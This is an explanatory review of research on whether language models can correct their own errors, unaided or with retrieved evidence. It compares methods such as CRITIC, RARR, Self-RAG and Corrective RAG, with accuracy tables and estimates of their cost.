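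The knowledge loop of Ji and colleagues requires the probability of each token, which makes it harder to use with some commercial models. Models available only through a company's interface may not provide these probabilities (Tonmoy, Zaman and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of Hallucination Mitigation Techniques in Large Language Models*).

Developers can also train a model to correct itself instead of prompting it to. Kamoi and colleagues found that this works on many tasks if there is enough training data. One example is SelFee, a 2023 model trained on about 178,000 pieces of feedback written by ChatGPT. Newer reasoning models can check their work in the text they write before answering.

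A reasoning model that checks its own claims saves the developer from building a checking loop, but it also removes the separation between drafting and checking that helped Chain-of-Verification. When the model checks a claim a few lines after writing it, any error is still in its context, as in that method's joint version. Training may make the model less likely to repeat the error. A developer who doesn't want to depend on that can send the checking question to the model in a new conversation, without the draft.

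## Whether a model can find its own errors unaided

A model can often find its own errors without outside help if the question contains everything needed to check the answer, as a logic puzzle does. There is much less evidence that it can find its own false statements about people, dates or publications. Unaided revision can also lower accuracy, because the model will change some answers that were right.

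### The sceptical argument

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer doesn't simply give the correct answer at the first attempt. Spelled out, the argument against intrinsic self-correction has three steps:

1. To reject a false claim, a model needs information against it.
2. If the model had this information, it would have used it in the draft.
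3. A critique that adds no information therefore can't help.

The first premise holds for replacing a false claim with a true one, but a model needs less evidence to withdraw a claim. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. At least two had to be wrong, so anyone comparing them could tell, without knowing the right date, that the model was guessing. Disagreement between samples is a good reason to answer "I don't know", though it doesn't help the model find the true date. Comparing samples also misses consistent errors, because a model that has learned a popular misconception may give the same false answer every time.

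The second premise is often false. A model doesn't gather everything in its weights that bears on a question before it writes. In the Chain-of-Verification example, ChatGPT could recall Hillary Clinton's birthplace but didn't use it when listing politicians. A puzzle gives the model the information in the question, but the model may still break one of the rules.

The sceptical argument therefore doesn't prove that unaided critique is useless. Whether critique helps in practice depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many correct answers it changes to wrong ones.

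### The condition for a net gain

Suppose a model reviews all its answers, flags some as wrong and rewrites those. Accuracy rises only if

share wrong × share of those flagged × share of those repaired > share right × share of those flagged × share of those spoiled

Self-correction can lower accuracy even when a model flags wrong answers at four times the rate of right ones. For example, a model might answer 80% of questions correctly at first, then flag 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. If it corrects 30% of the flagged wrong answers and spoils 50% of the flagged right ones, it gains 20% × 40% × 30% = 2.4 percentage points and loses 80% × 10% × 50% = 4.0 points, so its accuracy falls by 1.6 points.

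The table keeps these rates and changes only the starting accuracy.

| Right at first | Points gained | Points lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.0 | 2.5 | +3.5 |
| 70% | 3.6 | 3.5 | +0.1 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 4.0 | −1.6 |
| 95% | 0.6 | 4.75 | −4.15 |

A critic that helps a weak model can harm a strong one. If a model is right 95% of the time, review becomes harmful once the critic flags more than about 1.3% of the right answers.

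A model can also withdraw the answers it flags instead of rewriting them. In the 80% example, it would withdraw 8 wrong answers and 8 right ones out of every 100. Wrong answers would fall from 20 to 12, whereas rewriting would increase them to 21.6. A critic that is too unreliable to improve accuracy may therefore still reduce hallucination, though some right answers would be lost. Most experiments on self-correction test only rewriting.

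### How an answer key inflated early results

By 2023, several papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues repeated two of the methods on school mathematics problems, multiple-choice common-sense questions, and 100 HotpotQA questions that the models had to answer from memory. In the original experiments, software checked each answer against an answer key and stopped the revision as soon as it was right. Huang and colleagues ran the methods first with the key and then without it, when the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

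| Model and test | First answer | With answer key | Unaided, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

With the answer key, the model revises only wrong answers, so its accuracy can't fall. Even random guessing would look like self-correction under this rule. On the common-sense questions, which have five options each, guessing at random among the options not yet rejected would be expected to raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to about 88% in two rounds, almost as high as the 89.7% in the table.

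Without the answer key, no score improved. One problem asks how much Terry spends in 30 days if he eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When prompted to review the answer and find problems with it, the model incorrectly identified a mistake and changed its answer to a wrong one. The same prompt led to a correction in another problem, about the cost of gift bags for a party. The first answer was $18 because the model had subtracted the absent guests twice, and the revised answer was the correct $24.

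A request to "find problems" implies that there are some, so Huang and colleagues tried three requests with more neutral wording on two other models, using 200 questions per test. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3 percentage points after two rounds, a net loss of one to six correct answers. This could be chance, so the experiment shows no benefit for this model, but no clear harm either. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 did far worse, with its mathematics score falling from 62% to between 30.5% and 41.5%, depending on the wording.

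The researchers found two other ways in which studies had overstated the benefit. One was to ignore the extra calls a method made to the model. In multi-agent debate, for example, several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per problem, debate solved 83.0% of the mathematics problems, but voting among nine independent answers solved 88.2%.

Self-correction can appear to help when the first prompt is poor. In one task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but the first prompt didn't clearly say that it had to use all of them. Self-correction raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%, because the feedback prompt pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model used 81.8% of the words at the first attempt, and self-correction reduced this to 75.1%.

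In their 2024 review, Kamoi and colleagues found no study in which prompting a model for feedback on its own answers had worked on general tasks. The successful studies used reliable external feedback, large-scale training or tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

### Mixed results on factual questions

Li, Yang and Ettinger (2024), in *When Hindsight is Not 20/20*, had GPT-3.5 write four answers to each question, criticise each one, and then write a final answer from all of them. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, a score for similarity to the reference answers rose from 66.8 to 72.8. With the four answers but no critiques, the score was 60.7, so the critiques seem to have helped. But the score doesn't measure truth directly, so better wording may explain part of the gain.

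On HotpotQA, whose questions require the model to connect several facts, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 76.2%, based on 1,000 answers graded by hand.

Starting accuracy explains some of this difference. Li and colleagues grouped the HotpotQA questions by how many of the model's first answers were right. Reflection tended to help when most were wrong and to do harm when most were right. In a follow-up with ten answers per question, some of them artificially made wrong, reflection stopped helping once the share of right answers reached about 20% for easy questions, 30% for medium questions and 50% for hard ones.

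A user can't know how many of the answers are right, so Li and colleagues propose using disagreement among them instead. The system should leave the answers alone if they agree and can ask for a critique if they differ. This method uses the uncertainty that the first premise of the sceptical argument leaves out. Asking GPT-4 to estimate the share of right answers directly did not work well.

*HaluEval-Wild* (Zhu, Yang and Sun, 2024) tested self-reflection on 500 difficult requests that people had sent to ChatGPT. Hallucination rates generally fell when models reviewed their answers, and fell further when the prompt also described the type of error the request tends to cause. The result with this description isn't evidence of intrinsic self-correction, because people had checked which type each request belonged to, so the model was given outside information. For one type, requests for details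 the model can't have, such as live data, the description comes close to telling the model to abstain. The benchmark counts a model's admission that it can't answer as free of hallucination, so even the smaller improvement without the description may come from abstaining more often instead of finding the right answer.

### Puzzles that a model can check

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (June 2026) tested newer models and found much better results on some tasks. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, where the model must set each variable to true or false so that a list of conditions is met. Suppose the conditions are "A or B is true" and "A is false or C is true". If the model's draft sets A to true and both B and C to false, it fails the second condition. The model can notice this by rereading the conditions and fix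 it by setting C to true.

The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. The repaired and spoiled shares are calculated from the published results.

| Model | Test | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
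| DeepSeek V3.1 | SAT | 78.6% | 68% | under 1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SAT | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | expert questions | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | expert questions | 13.5% | 17% | 63% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | expert questions | 34.2% | 16% | 27% | 35.4% |

On SAT, the models corrected most of their wrong answers and changed almost none of their right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy also rose slightly on the expert questions, but revision there looked more like guessing again. Claude Haiku 4.5 initially got 22 of the 200 questions right. It then changed 17 of these to wrong answers and 22 wrong answers to right ones. Its total rose only because so many of its first answers were wrong.

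Stav and colleagues also compared 23 kinds of problem from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The changes below are averages over five models.

| Task | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles (working out who owns what from clues) | +16.2 |
| Time arithmetic | +12.7 |
| Counting objects | +10.1 |
| Causal understanding | +1.1 |
| Questions about sport | −2.5 |
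| Film recommendations | −4.3 |

Two judge models rated how easy each task's answers are to check and how much reasoning the task needs. Gains were larger on tasks rated easier to check (a correlation of 0.65) and on tasks rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). When a model recommends a film, it has little to check its answer against, so a second look mostly gives it a chance to change the answer rather than correct it.

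Some of these gains may come from the prompt problem that Huang and colleagues described. For the open-ended BIG-Bench questions, the first prompt told the model to act as a "precise short-answer engine" and give the exact answer requested. The revision prompt let it write out its reasoning first. DeepSeek V3.1's improvement on these questions, from 35.3% to 47.0%, may therefore reflect working through the problem for the first time. Stav and colleagues checked that the revision prompt added no information about the task, but letting a model reason can improve its answers even without new information. They also didn't compare revision with voting.

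Self-correction may not improve results even when answers are easy to check. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several self-correction methods on five reasoning tasks, including the Game of 24, in *Beyond Output Critique*. The table shows the results for Self-Refine, a widely used method in which the model writes feedback on its answer and then revises it. The two middle columns are again calculated from the published figures.

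| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 33% | 65% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.7% | 33% | 45% | 52.0% |
| o3-mini | 86.7% | 85% | 13% | 86.7% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and GPT-4o spoiled a larger share of its right ones. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy nearly doubled, while DeepSeek-R1's fell by more than 30 points. Accuracy rises only when a model corrects more answers than it spoils, and GPT-4o had more wrong answers to correct because its starting accuracy was lower.

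DeepSeek-R1 rejected surprisingly many correct solutions for a problem that is so easy to check. The wording of the prompts may matter, since Stav and colleagues told their models to verify each SAT condition in turn, while Self-Refine's prompts are for more general feedback. Technical failures are also possible. Another method in the same comparison reduced o3-mini's score on the Game of 24 from 86.7% to zero, which looks more like a problem with answer formatting than with the model's judgement.

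Wan and colleagues' own method does better by relying less on criticising the draft. The model first restates the problem as a list of variables and constraints, then uses the list to write a new solution. Mean accuracy over the five tasks rose from 73% to 78% for o3-mini and from 69% to 72% for DeepSeek-R1. The model may be solving the problem again with a better plan, without identifying what was wrong with the first answer.

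### When the model has seen the right answer

Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, on arithmetic, logic and common sense. After each wrong answer, they showed the model its reasoning and, unlike in intrinsic self-correction, the right answer. The model then wrote itself a hint, which was not allowed to contain the answer, and tried the question again with it.

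Accuracy rose by an average of only 4.4 points. The models retried only wrong answers, so they could not change a right answer to a wrong one. Some of the gain may also have come from having another try. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan argue that a model that can't explain its error after seeing the right answer is unlikely to explain it without seeing that answer.

This inference is reasonable for these models, but it doesn't set a strict upper limit on self-correction. Writing a useful hint without giving away the answer is a different skill from repairing a draft. A model might fix a faulty SAT solution by checking each condition, yet be unable to write a hint that would have prevented the mistake.

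Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Many long hints repeated themselves, continued the text of the problem or made irrelevant statements. Harder problems might produce both longer hints and more failures, so the researchers examined 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand. The long hints were still mostly unsuccessful. Asking for a longer critique is unlikely to help, at least for these small models.

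### The same error in the user's message

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested the second premise of the sceptical argument by changing only who appears to have made an error. In one version, the user asks what 1 + 1 is, and the model's reply begins by saying that the answer is 3. In the other, the user says that the answer is 3. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it must have had the information it needed to correct its own error.

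Tsui measured the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own / accuracy when the error is the user's)

A value of 0 means that the model corrects both equally well, and 1 means that it never corrects its own. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 0.645. The last column below shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply and let the model continue.

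| Source of the errors | Corrected in the user's message | Corrected in the model's reply | In the model's reply, after "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions with a wrong answer | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics with an inserted error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with errors made by other models | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

These results contradict the second premise, since the models often had the information and didn't use it. But every problem in this test contains an error, so the experiment can't show how many right answers a model would change to wrong ones if software added "Wait" to every answer.

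In the blind spot test, nobody asks the model to review its answer, and it can stop writing without doing so. The test therefore doesn't directly measure how well a model responds to a request for critique. The usual self-reflection loop does ask for a critique, which may reduce the blind spot. A developer could also present the draft as text the user wrote. This would still be intrinsic self-correction, because the model would receive no new information about the question.

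Tsui also looked for the cause in two small models. He measured the average difference between a model's internal vectors when the error was its own and when it was the user's. He then shifted the vectors towards the user's version while the model processed its own error. On the school mathematics problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's correction rate from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 2.8% for a random shift of the same size. The model's internal representation of whose text it is reading therefore affects whether it corrects an error.

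### Errors of fact

Inserted errors may be easier to correct than those a model makes on its own. Tsui therefore also collected wrong answers that two small models had produced and presented them as the user's. Qwen2.5-7B corrected about 4 of its 76 factual errors (5.3%), and Llama-3.1-8B corrected about 14 of its 130 (10.8%). Moving an error into the user's message can't help if the model hasn't learned the right answer.

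Llama-3.1-8B corrected only 4.3% of its own errors in mathematics, an even lower rate than for facts, so the figures don't support a simple division between reasoning errors that models can correct and factual errors that they can't. A model's real mistakes tend to be on questions that are hard for it, whether it has to recall a date or work out a proof. Self-correction seems to depend on whether checking an answer is easier than producing one, as it is for a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem but not for a single question about someone's birthday.

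Larger models know more facts, so they probably correct a larger share of their factual errors than these two did. They also make fewer errors, so revision has fewer answers to fix and more correct ones it could spoil. Few of the newer experiments test only factual recall. The closest in Stav and colleagues' work are the sports questions, where revision lowered accuracy by 2.5 points, and the expert questions, which mix knowledge with reasoning.

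### What training changes

Tsui suggests that models rarely correct themselves because their training examples rarely contain self-correction. He counted words such as "Wait" and "However" in datasets used for post-training. The typical answer contained none of these words in five ordinary datasets, but 30 in one collection of text by reasoning models and 170 in another.

He then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning, far fewer than earlier methods often needed. On the school mathematics problems, the share of its own errors that the model corrected rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. The blind spot shrank by 76% on average over the three tests. Some of this came from the model getting worse at correcting errors in the user's message, where its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 55.6% in school mathematics, but most came from it getting better at correcting its own. Nearly all the training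 examples were about subjects other than mathematics, so the model seems to have learned a general habit of re-examining what it has written.

Reasoning models, which have learned from such text on a much larger scale, show little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. They already revise as they reason, so a further round of revision helps them less. In Wan and colleagues' experiments, Self-Refine lowered mean accuracy from 73% to 70% for o3-mini and from 69% to 61% for DeepSeek-R1. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan found that small reasoning models gained no more from their own hints than other small models did.

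It is less clear whether this training reduces false statements of fact. OpenAI's tests with browsing off had mixed results. On biographies, GPT-5 thinking had an error rate of 3.7%, while o3, also a reasoning model, had an error rate of 24.2%. On SimpleQA, o3 almost never abstained, even though it got about half of the questions wrong.

Both models reason before they answer, so long reasoning alone can't explain the difference between them. GPT-5 may store more facts, or OpenAI may have trained it to be more careful about uncertain ones. To measure what reasoning contributes, researchers could give one model the same factual questions with long reasoning switched on and off, and count its right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. If reasoning helps the model recall facts, right answers should increase. If it only helps identify uncertain answers, abstentions should replace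 some of the wrong answers.

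## Self-checking against retrieved evidence

A model checks its answers better when it can look things up. In *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT reviewed and revised its answers to factual questions. Its average score rose by 7.7 points out of 100 when it could search Google, but by only 2.3 points when it followed the same steps from memory.

For factual claims, *external feedback* (information from outside the model) is usually retrieved text.

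### Reading instead of remembering

DeepSeek-V3 can't correctly give Adam Kalai's birthday on its own. But if it retrieves a page that places the birthday in autumn, it can reject the answer "3 July" by comparing two short texts, even if the page doesn't give the exact date.

A retrieved passage can contain every key word of a claim and still contradict it. Suppose a draft dates *The Shining* to 1979, and the search returns "Stephen King published *The Dead Zone* in 1979, two years after *The Shining*". In *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to catch such accidental matches by removing the strongest piece of evidence, or changing the formatting, and measuring support again. Real support should survive these changes, although a true claim that only one passage supports may fail when that passage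 is removed. They train a detector on these support scores, and it reached an AUROC of 0.88 with Llama-2-13B.

### Searching after the draft

An early system, RARR, checks a finished draft in four steps, which Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, describe:

1. A language model writes questions that cover the facts in the draft.
2. Software enters each question into Google and keeps the most relevant passage of about four sentences.
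3. The model decides whether the draft and the passage give the same answer to the question.
4. If they disagree, the model edits the draft, changing as little as possible.

In one example, the draft states that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils about every 45 minutes. The search finds an article that gives an interval of about two hours, and the model changes only the figure in the draft.

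Human raters judged what share of the sentences the retrieved evidence fully supported.

| Type of draft | Supported before editing | Supported after editing | Drafts that kept their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

The raters already had RARR's evidence when they scored the unedited drafts, so the increase measures what editing added to retrieval. The increase is modest, and more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after editing.

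CRITIC gives the model more control over the search. After answering a question, the model is prompted to say what is wrong with its answer. It writes a search query, reads up to 400 characters from the top page, and may search again before writing a critique and a new answer. The cycle repeats up to three times.

The table gives average F1 scores (word overlap with the right answer) on three sets of 500 questions. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

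| Method | text-davinci-003 (an older OpenAI model) | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from memory | 59.7 | 62.1 |
| Voting among ten answers from memory | 60.2 | 64.6 |
| Answer, then critique from memory | 59.7 | 64.4 |
| Search while answering | 60.2 | 61.6 |
| Search while answering, then critique with search | 65.3 | 68.0 |
| Answer from memory, then critique with search | 65.3 | 69.8 |

Neither search nor critique helped much by itself, but using them together did. The comparison doesn't fully separate their effects, because critique with search also gives the model extra evidence. A fairer test would give the model the same passages with and without a request for critique.

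The order of searching and answering also seems to matter. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, searching while answering lowered ChatGPT's score from 79.2 to 69.8, perhaps because poor search results replaced correct knowledge the model already had. CRITIC, which starts from an answer the model remembers, avoided this loss and scored 81.7. But voting without any search scored 81.3, so search added little on trivia. Most of the gain came from the other two datasets.

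CRITIC also changes some right answers to wrong ones. When Gou and colleagues used an answer key to restrict revision to wrong answers, ChatGPT's average rose by about 4.6 points, to 74.5.

### Checking while writing

In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a model to check each sentence as it writes. They added four kinds of marker to its vocabulary.

| Marker | What it records | Values |
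|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | whether documents would help at this point | yes, no, continue |
| Relevance | whether a passage helps with the request | relevant, irrelevant |
| Support | whether the passage supports the new sentence | fully, partly, not at all |
| Usefulness | how useful the response is | 1 to 5 |

GPT-4 labelled thousands of examples for each kind of marker. A smaller critic model learned from these labels and inserted markers into 150,000 training examples. The main model then learned to predict the markers like any other tokens, so it doesn't need the critic when it answers users.

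If the model decides to retrieve, it writes a candidate for the next sentence from each passage. Software ranks the candidates by

score = p + 1.0 × relevance + 1.0 × support + 0.5 × usefulness

where p is the probability the model gives to the sentence and the other terms are the probabilities of the best marker of each kind. Suppose one candidate has p = 0.5 and support of 0.4, and another has p = 0.3 and support of 0.9. If both have relevance of 0.9 and usefulness of 0.8, they score 2.2 and 2.5. The better-supported sentence wins although the model found it less probable.

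The most informative baseline is a model of the same size, trained on the same requests and answers but without passages or markers. It received retrieved documents only during the test.

| Test | Baseline with retrieval | Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA (questions about obscure subjects), correct | 48.7% | 54.9% |
| TriviaQA, correct | 57.3% | 66.4% |
| Biographies, FActScore | 78.2% | 81.2% |
| ASQA (long answers), correctness score | 31.0 | 30.0 |
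| ASQA, citation precision | 5.0 | 66.9 |

Citations improved by far the most, while correctness on the same long answers did not improve. Some of the citation gain probably comes from learning to attach passages to sentences, which the baseline was not trained to do. But the support check also contributed, since results on ASQA fell when Asai and colleagues removed its score from the ranking. Giving that score more weight made citations more precise but the writing less fluent.

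The method depends on this training. *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports that with an ordinary Llama 2 model that had never learned the markers, Self-RAG's procedure scored 29.0% on PopQA, compared with 50.5% for plain retrieval.

### Grading the passages first

Yan and colleagues' Corrective RAG checks the retrieved passages before the language model writes anything. A small evaluator model scores about ten passages for relevance, each from −1 to 1, and the highest score determines the next step. The thresholds below are for PopQA and come from *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2026).

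| Highest score | What the system does |
|---|---|
| above 0.59 | keeps the passages but cuts out irrelevant parts |
| from −0.99 to 0.59 | does the same and adds results from a web search |
| below −0.99 | discards the passages and relies on the web search |

The evaluator grades relevance, not whether the context is sufficient, so an on-topic passage without the answer can still pass.

On PopQA, the full method raised accuracy from 52.8% to 59.8% when the generator was Self-RAG's trained model. The researchers also tested simpler versions.

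| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 52.8% |
| Plain retrieval plus web results for every question | 53.8% |
| Corrective RAG without cutting out irrelevant parts | 54.2% |
| Corrective RAG without the option to discard all passages | 59.5% |
| Full Corrective RAG | 59.8% |

Extra web results account for only about one of the seven points. Most of the gain comes from cutting irrelevant text out of the passages, and the option to discard them all adds almost nothing. The small effect of discarding is less surprising because the threshold is −0.99, so the system discards all the passages only when the evaluator is almost certain they are irrelevant, and the middle option searches the web anyway.

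### Detecting and repairing claims

These results come from models that are now old, and they give little guidance on what a system should do after it finds an unsupported claim. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared three kinds of repair on RAGTruth, the dataset in which people marked the unsupported parts of answers. A detector based on Llama-2-13B first checked 2,700 answers and flagged 916.

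| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| People had marked unsupported text | 740 | 203 |
| People had marked nothing | 176 | 1,581 |

The detector missed 203 of the 943 faulty answers (22%), and no later step could repair them. This result came from the best of five training runs, one of which failed.

Software then split the flagged answers into 7,926 claims, and a second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, judged 3,014 of them unsupported. One such claim was that a woman was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison, but the source gave only the possible prison term. The system can repair a claim by deleting all of it, including any part that is right, by replacing it with a sentence from the source, or by rewriting it, here as "She could face 15 years in prison". If a replacement or rewrite fails a further check, the system uses a simpler repair.

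Three judge models from different families assessed the results. The last three columns show the drop, in percentage points, in the share of answers each judge labeled as hallucinated.

| Repair | Text kept | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 64% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 75% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 80% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

All three judges ranked deletion first, but their estimates of how much it helped differed by a factor of nine. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.07 to 0.48 between pairs of judges. Most of the disagreement comes from excessive strictness, because a judge that rates nearly every answer as flawed can't register an improvement. Of the 176 flagged answers in which people had marked nothing, Qwen classified 26% as clean, Llama 22% and Gemma 2%.

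The model that checked individual claims was also too strict. It flagged 86% of the claims that overlapped with errors marked by human annotators, but only 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped with a marked error. As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the clean answers, and deletion removed about a quarter of their text. Some of these edits may not have been harmful, because the annotators may have missed some errors.

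### Training agents to stay within the evidence

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (Jia, Chang and colleagues, October 2026) builds the check into training. The system divides the work among three agents, all versions of one language model. The first plans the query, the second selects passages, and the third writes the answer.

Training for correct answers alone does little to discourage unsupported additions. When asked what year the Eiffel Tower was completed, a model can answer 1889 and then add how many rivets it took, which the passage doesn't mention. The researchers therefore use the reward

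R = α × F1 − λ × H

where H is an estimate of hallucination risk, and α and λ set the balance between it and the F1 score. A small network computes H from the strength of certain attention heads' output while the model processes its answer.

The share of RAGTruth answers with unsupported claims was lower than with the strongest earlier multi-agent system, by 10.7 points with Qwen3-8B, 5.6 with Llama3-8B and 3.3 with Llama2-13B. Accuracy also improved. But the risk network learned from pairs of true and false statements, so it may be better at judging whether a claim is true than whether the evidence supports it. Even a perfect detector of falsehood would miss the unsupported rivet count in the example, because the count is about right.

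Every system in this comparison received a fixed set of passages, so the results don't show how well such agents do when they search the web. Google's repeated-search system runs new searches and checks whether the evidence is sufficient, but it doesn't check whether the evidence supports each claim in the final answer.

### Shared blind spots and false passages

In RARR, one model writes questions about a draft, compares the draft with the retrieved evidence, and edits the draft. If no question covers a fact, RARR doesn't search for evidence about it. Gao and colleagues inspected 40 drafts and found that the questions covered everything in just over 80% of them.

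The same model can also misread the evidence it retrieves. One draft correctly stated that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned an accurate page from MeTV, a channel that shows reruns, and RARR wrongly changed NBC to MeTV.

A false passage is harder to deal with because even a perfect reader will find that it supports the false claim. If a checker retrieves Lily Ray's invented story about a Google update, it will approve an answer that repeats the story and may wrongly revise one that denies it. A second model reading the same page won't help, so the system needs an independent source or a vetted collection.

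### When the draft steers the search

Searching with a claim as the query tends to return pages that repeat it. One draft stated that California produces the most peaches in the United States. When RARR used that sentence as the query, it found an article with the same claim. The neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that listed South Carolina. A checker should therefore search with open questions. Chain-of-Verification also worked better with open questions than with yes-or-no ones.

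The danger is greater for search agents, whose later queries depend on what they have already found. Mishra and colleagues list compounding hallucination among the main risks of such systems. If an agent picks the wrong person, checking each claim at the end could pass nearly every later claim, because pages about that person support them. It is probably safer to check a name or date before basing the next search on it.

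Correcting an error doesn't necessarily correct the claims that follow from it. In another of RARR's drafts, Homer Simpson has five fingers and so needs only one hand to count to five. RARR corrected the number to four but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand.

### Better scores from emptier answers

Deleting claims is the easiest way to reduce the share that lack support. EFEC, an editor that Gao and colleagues compared with RARR, often cut a whole answer down to one sentence, which improved support for the remaining text but lost most of the answer.

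To account for this, the researchers also measured preservation, which is zero if an edit changes the intended meaning and otherwise falls as the edit changes more characters. They combined support A and preservation P as 2AP / (A + P), which is low if either is low.

| Editor, on factual answers | Support | Preservation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| EFEC | 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| RARR | 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |

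EFEC would win if support were the only criterion. But a repair can preserve text without being useful. In one repair by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the system replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a source sentence about its menu, and the text-retention score counted this as content kept.

An important design choice is whether a system acts only on claims that the evidence contradicts or on every claim that it fails to confirm. RARR edits only after finding a disagreement, and it left untouched 90% of the factual answers that already had near-perfect support. But it leaves many invented details in place because no page contradicts them. The 2026 repair system removes or rewrites whatever it can't confirm, but it damages more text that was already sound. Someone who asks for a drug dose may prefer a missing detail to an invented one, but someone who wants a summary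 of restaurant reviews may not.

### What checking costs

The table lists how many model calls each method would make for one answer, estimated from its design. The estimates are for a case where RARR generates six questions and finds two disagreements, and CRITIC runs all three rounds with one search in each.

| Method | Calls to a language model | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | one answer | 1 |
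| Corrective RAG | one answer, sometimes one query (plus at least ten by the small evaluator) | 1–2 |
| CRITIC | one draft, at least two per round | 7 or more |
| Detection and deletion | one draft, one detection, about nine claims | about 11 |
| RARR | one draft, three sets of questions, six comparisons, two edits | 12 |

Self-RAG makes no separate checking calls, but writing a candidate from each of five passages can take up to five times as much computation.

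Yan and colleagues timed three of the methods on PopQA. Plain retrieval took 0.36 seconds per answer, Corrective RAG 0.51 and Self-RAG 0.74. These times cover only the generation phase, not the web searches, which could easily take longer.

A developer can reduce the delay by checking many claims at the same time, but RARR's edits have to run one after another because each works on the text that the last one produced. CRITIC gets most of its benefit from the first two or three rounds, so there is little reason to allow more. A developer can also save calls by checking claims only in answers that a lightweight detector flags, as Mulakkayala and colleagues did. Two thirds of the answers then skipped the check, but the detector missed 203 that it should have flagged.

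### When to add a separate checker or a person

A separate checker is worth adding if it judges evidence better than the generator does. Corrective RAG's evaluator has only 0.77 billion weights, but after training on examples from PopQA, it assessed retrieved passages correctly 84.3% of the time. ChatGPT's best result was 64.7%. A current general model would probably do much better than that, so a developer should repeat the comparison before training a special checker.

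The checker's false alarms matter more as the generator improves. In the RAGTruth experiment, about 17% of the claims that the researchers could compare with human marks were faulty. The checker caught 86% of these but also flagged 27% of the sound ones. If only 3% of a better generator's claims were faulty, the same checker would flag about ten sound claims for every faulty one. Automatically deleting flagged claims would then do more harm than good, though a person could still use the flags to decide where to look.

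None of these studies tested such a reviewer, but their figures allow a rough estimate of the work. With 40% of flags correct, a person has to check two or three flagged claims to find one real error. If each claim takes five minutes, as it roughly did for HalluHard's graders, that is about 12 minutes per error. A law firm may consider that time well spent on a court filing, but it is too long to spend on a trivia question.

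A reviewer who sees only flagged answers will miss whatever the detector misses. In the RAGTruth experiment, 203 of the 1,784 unflagged answers (about one in nine) were faulty. If a missed error could be serious, the reviewer should read at least a random sample of the unflagged answers.
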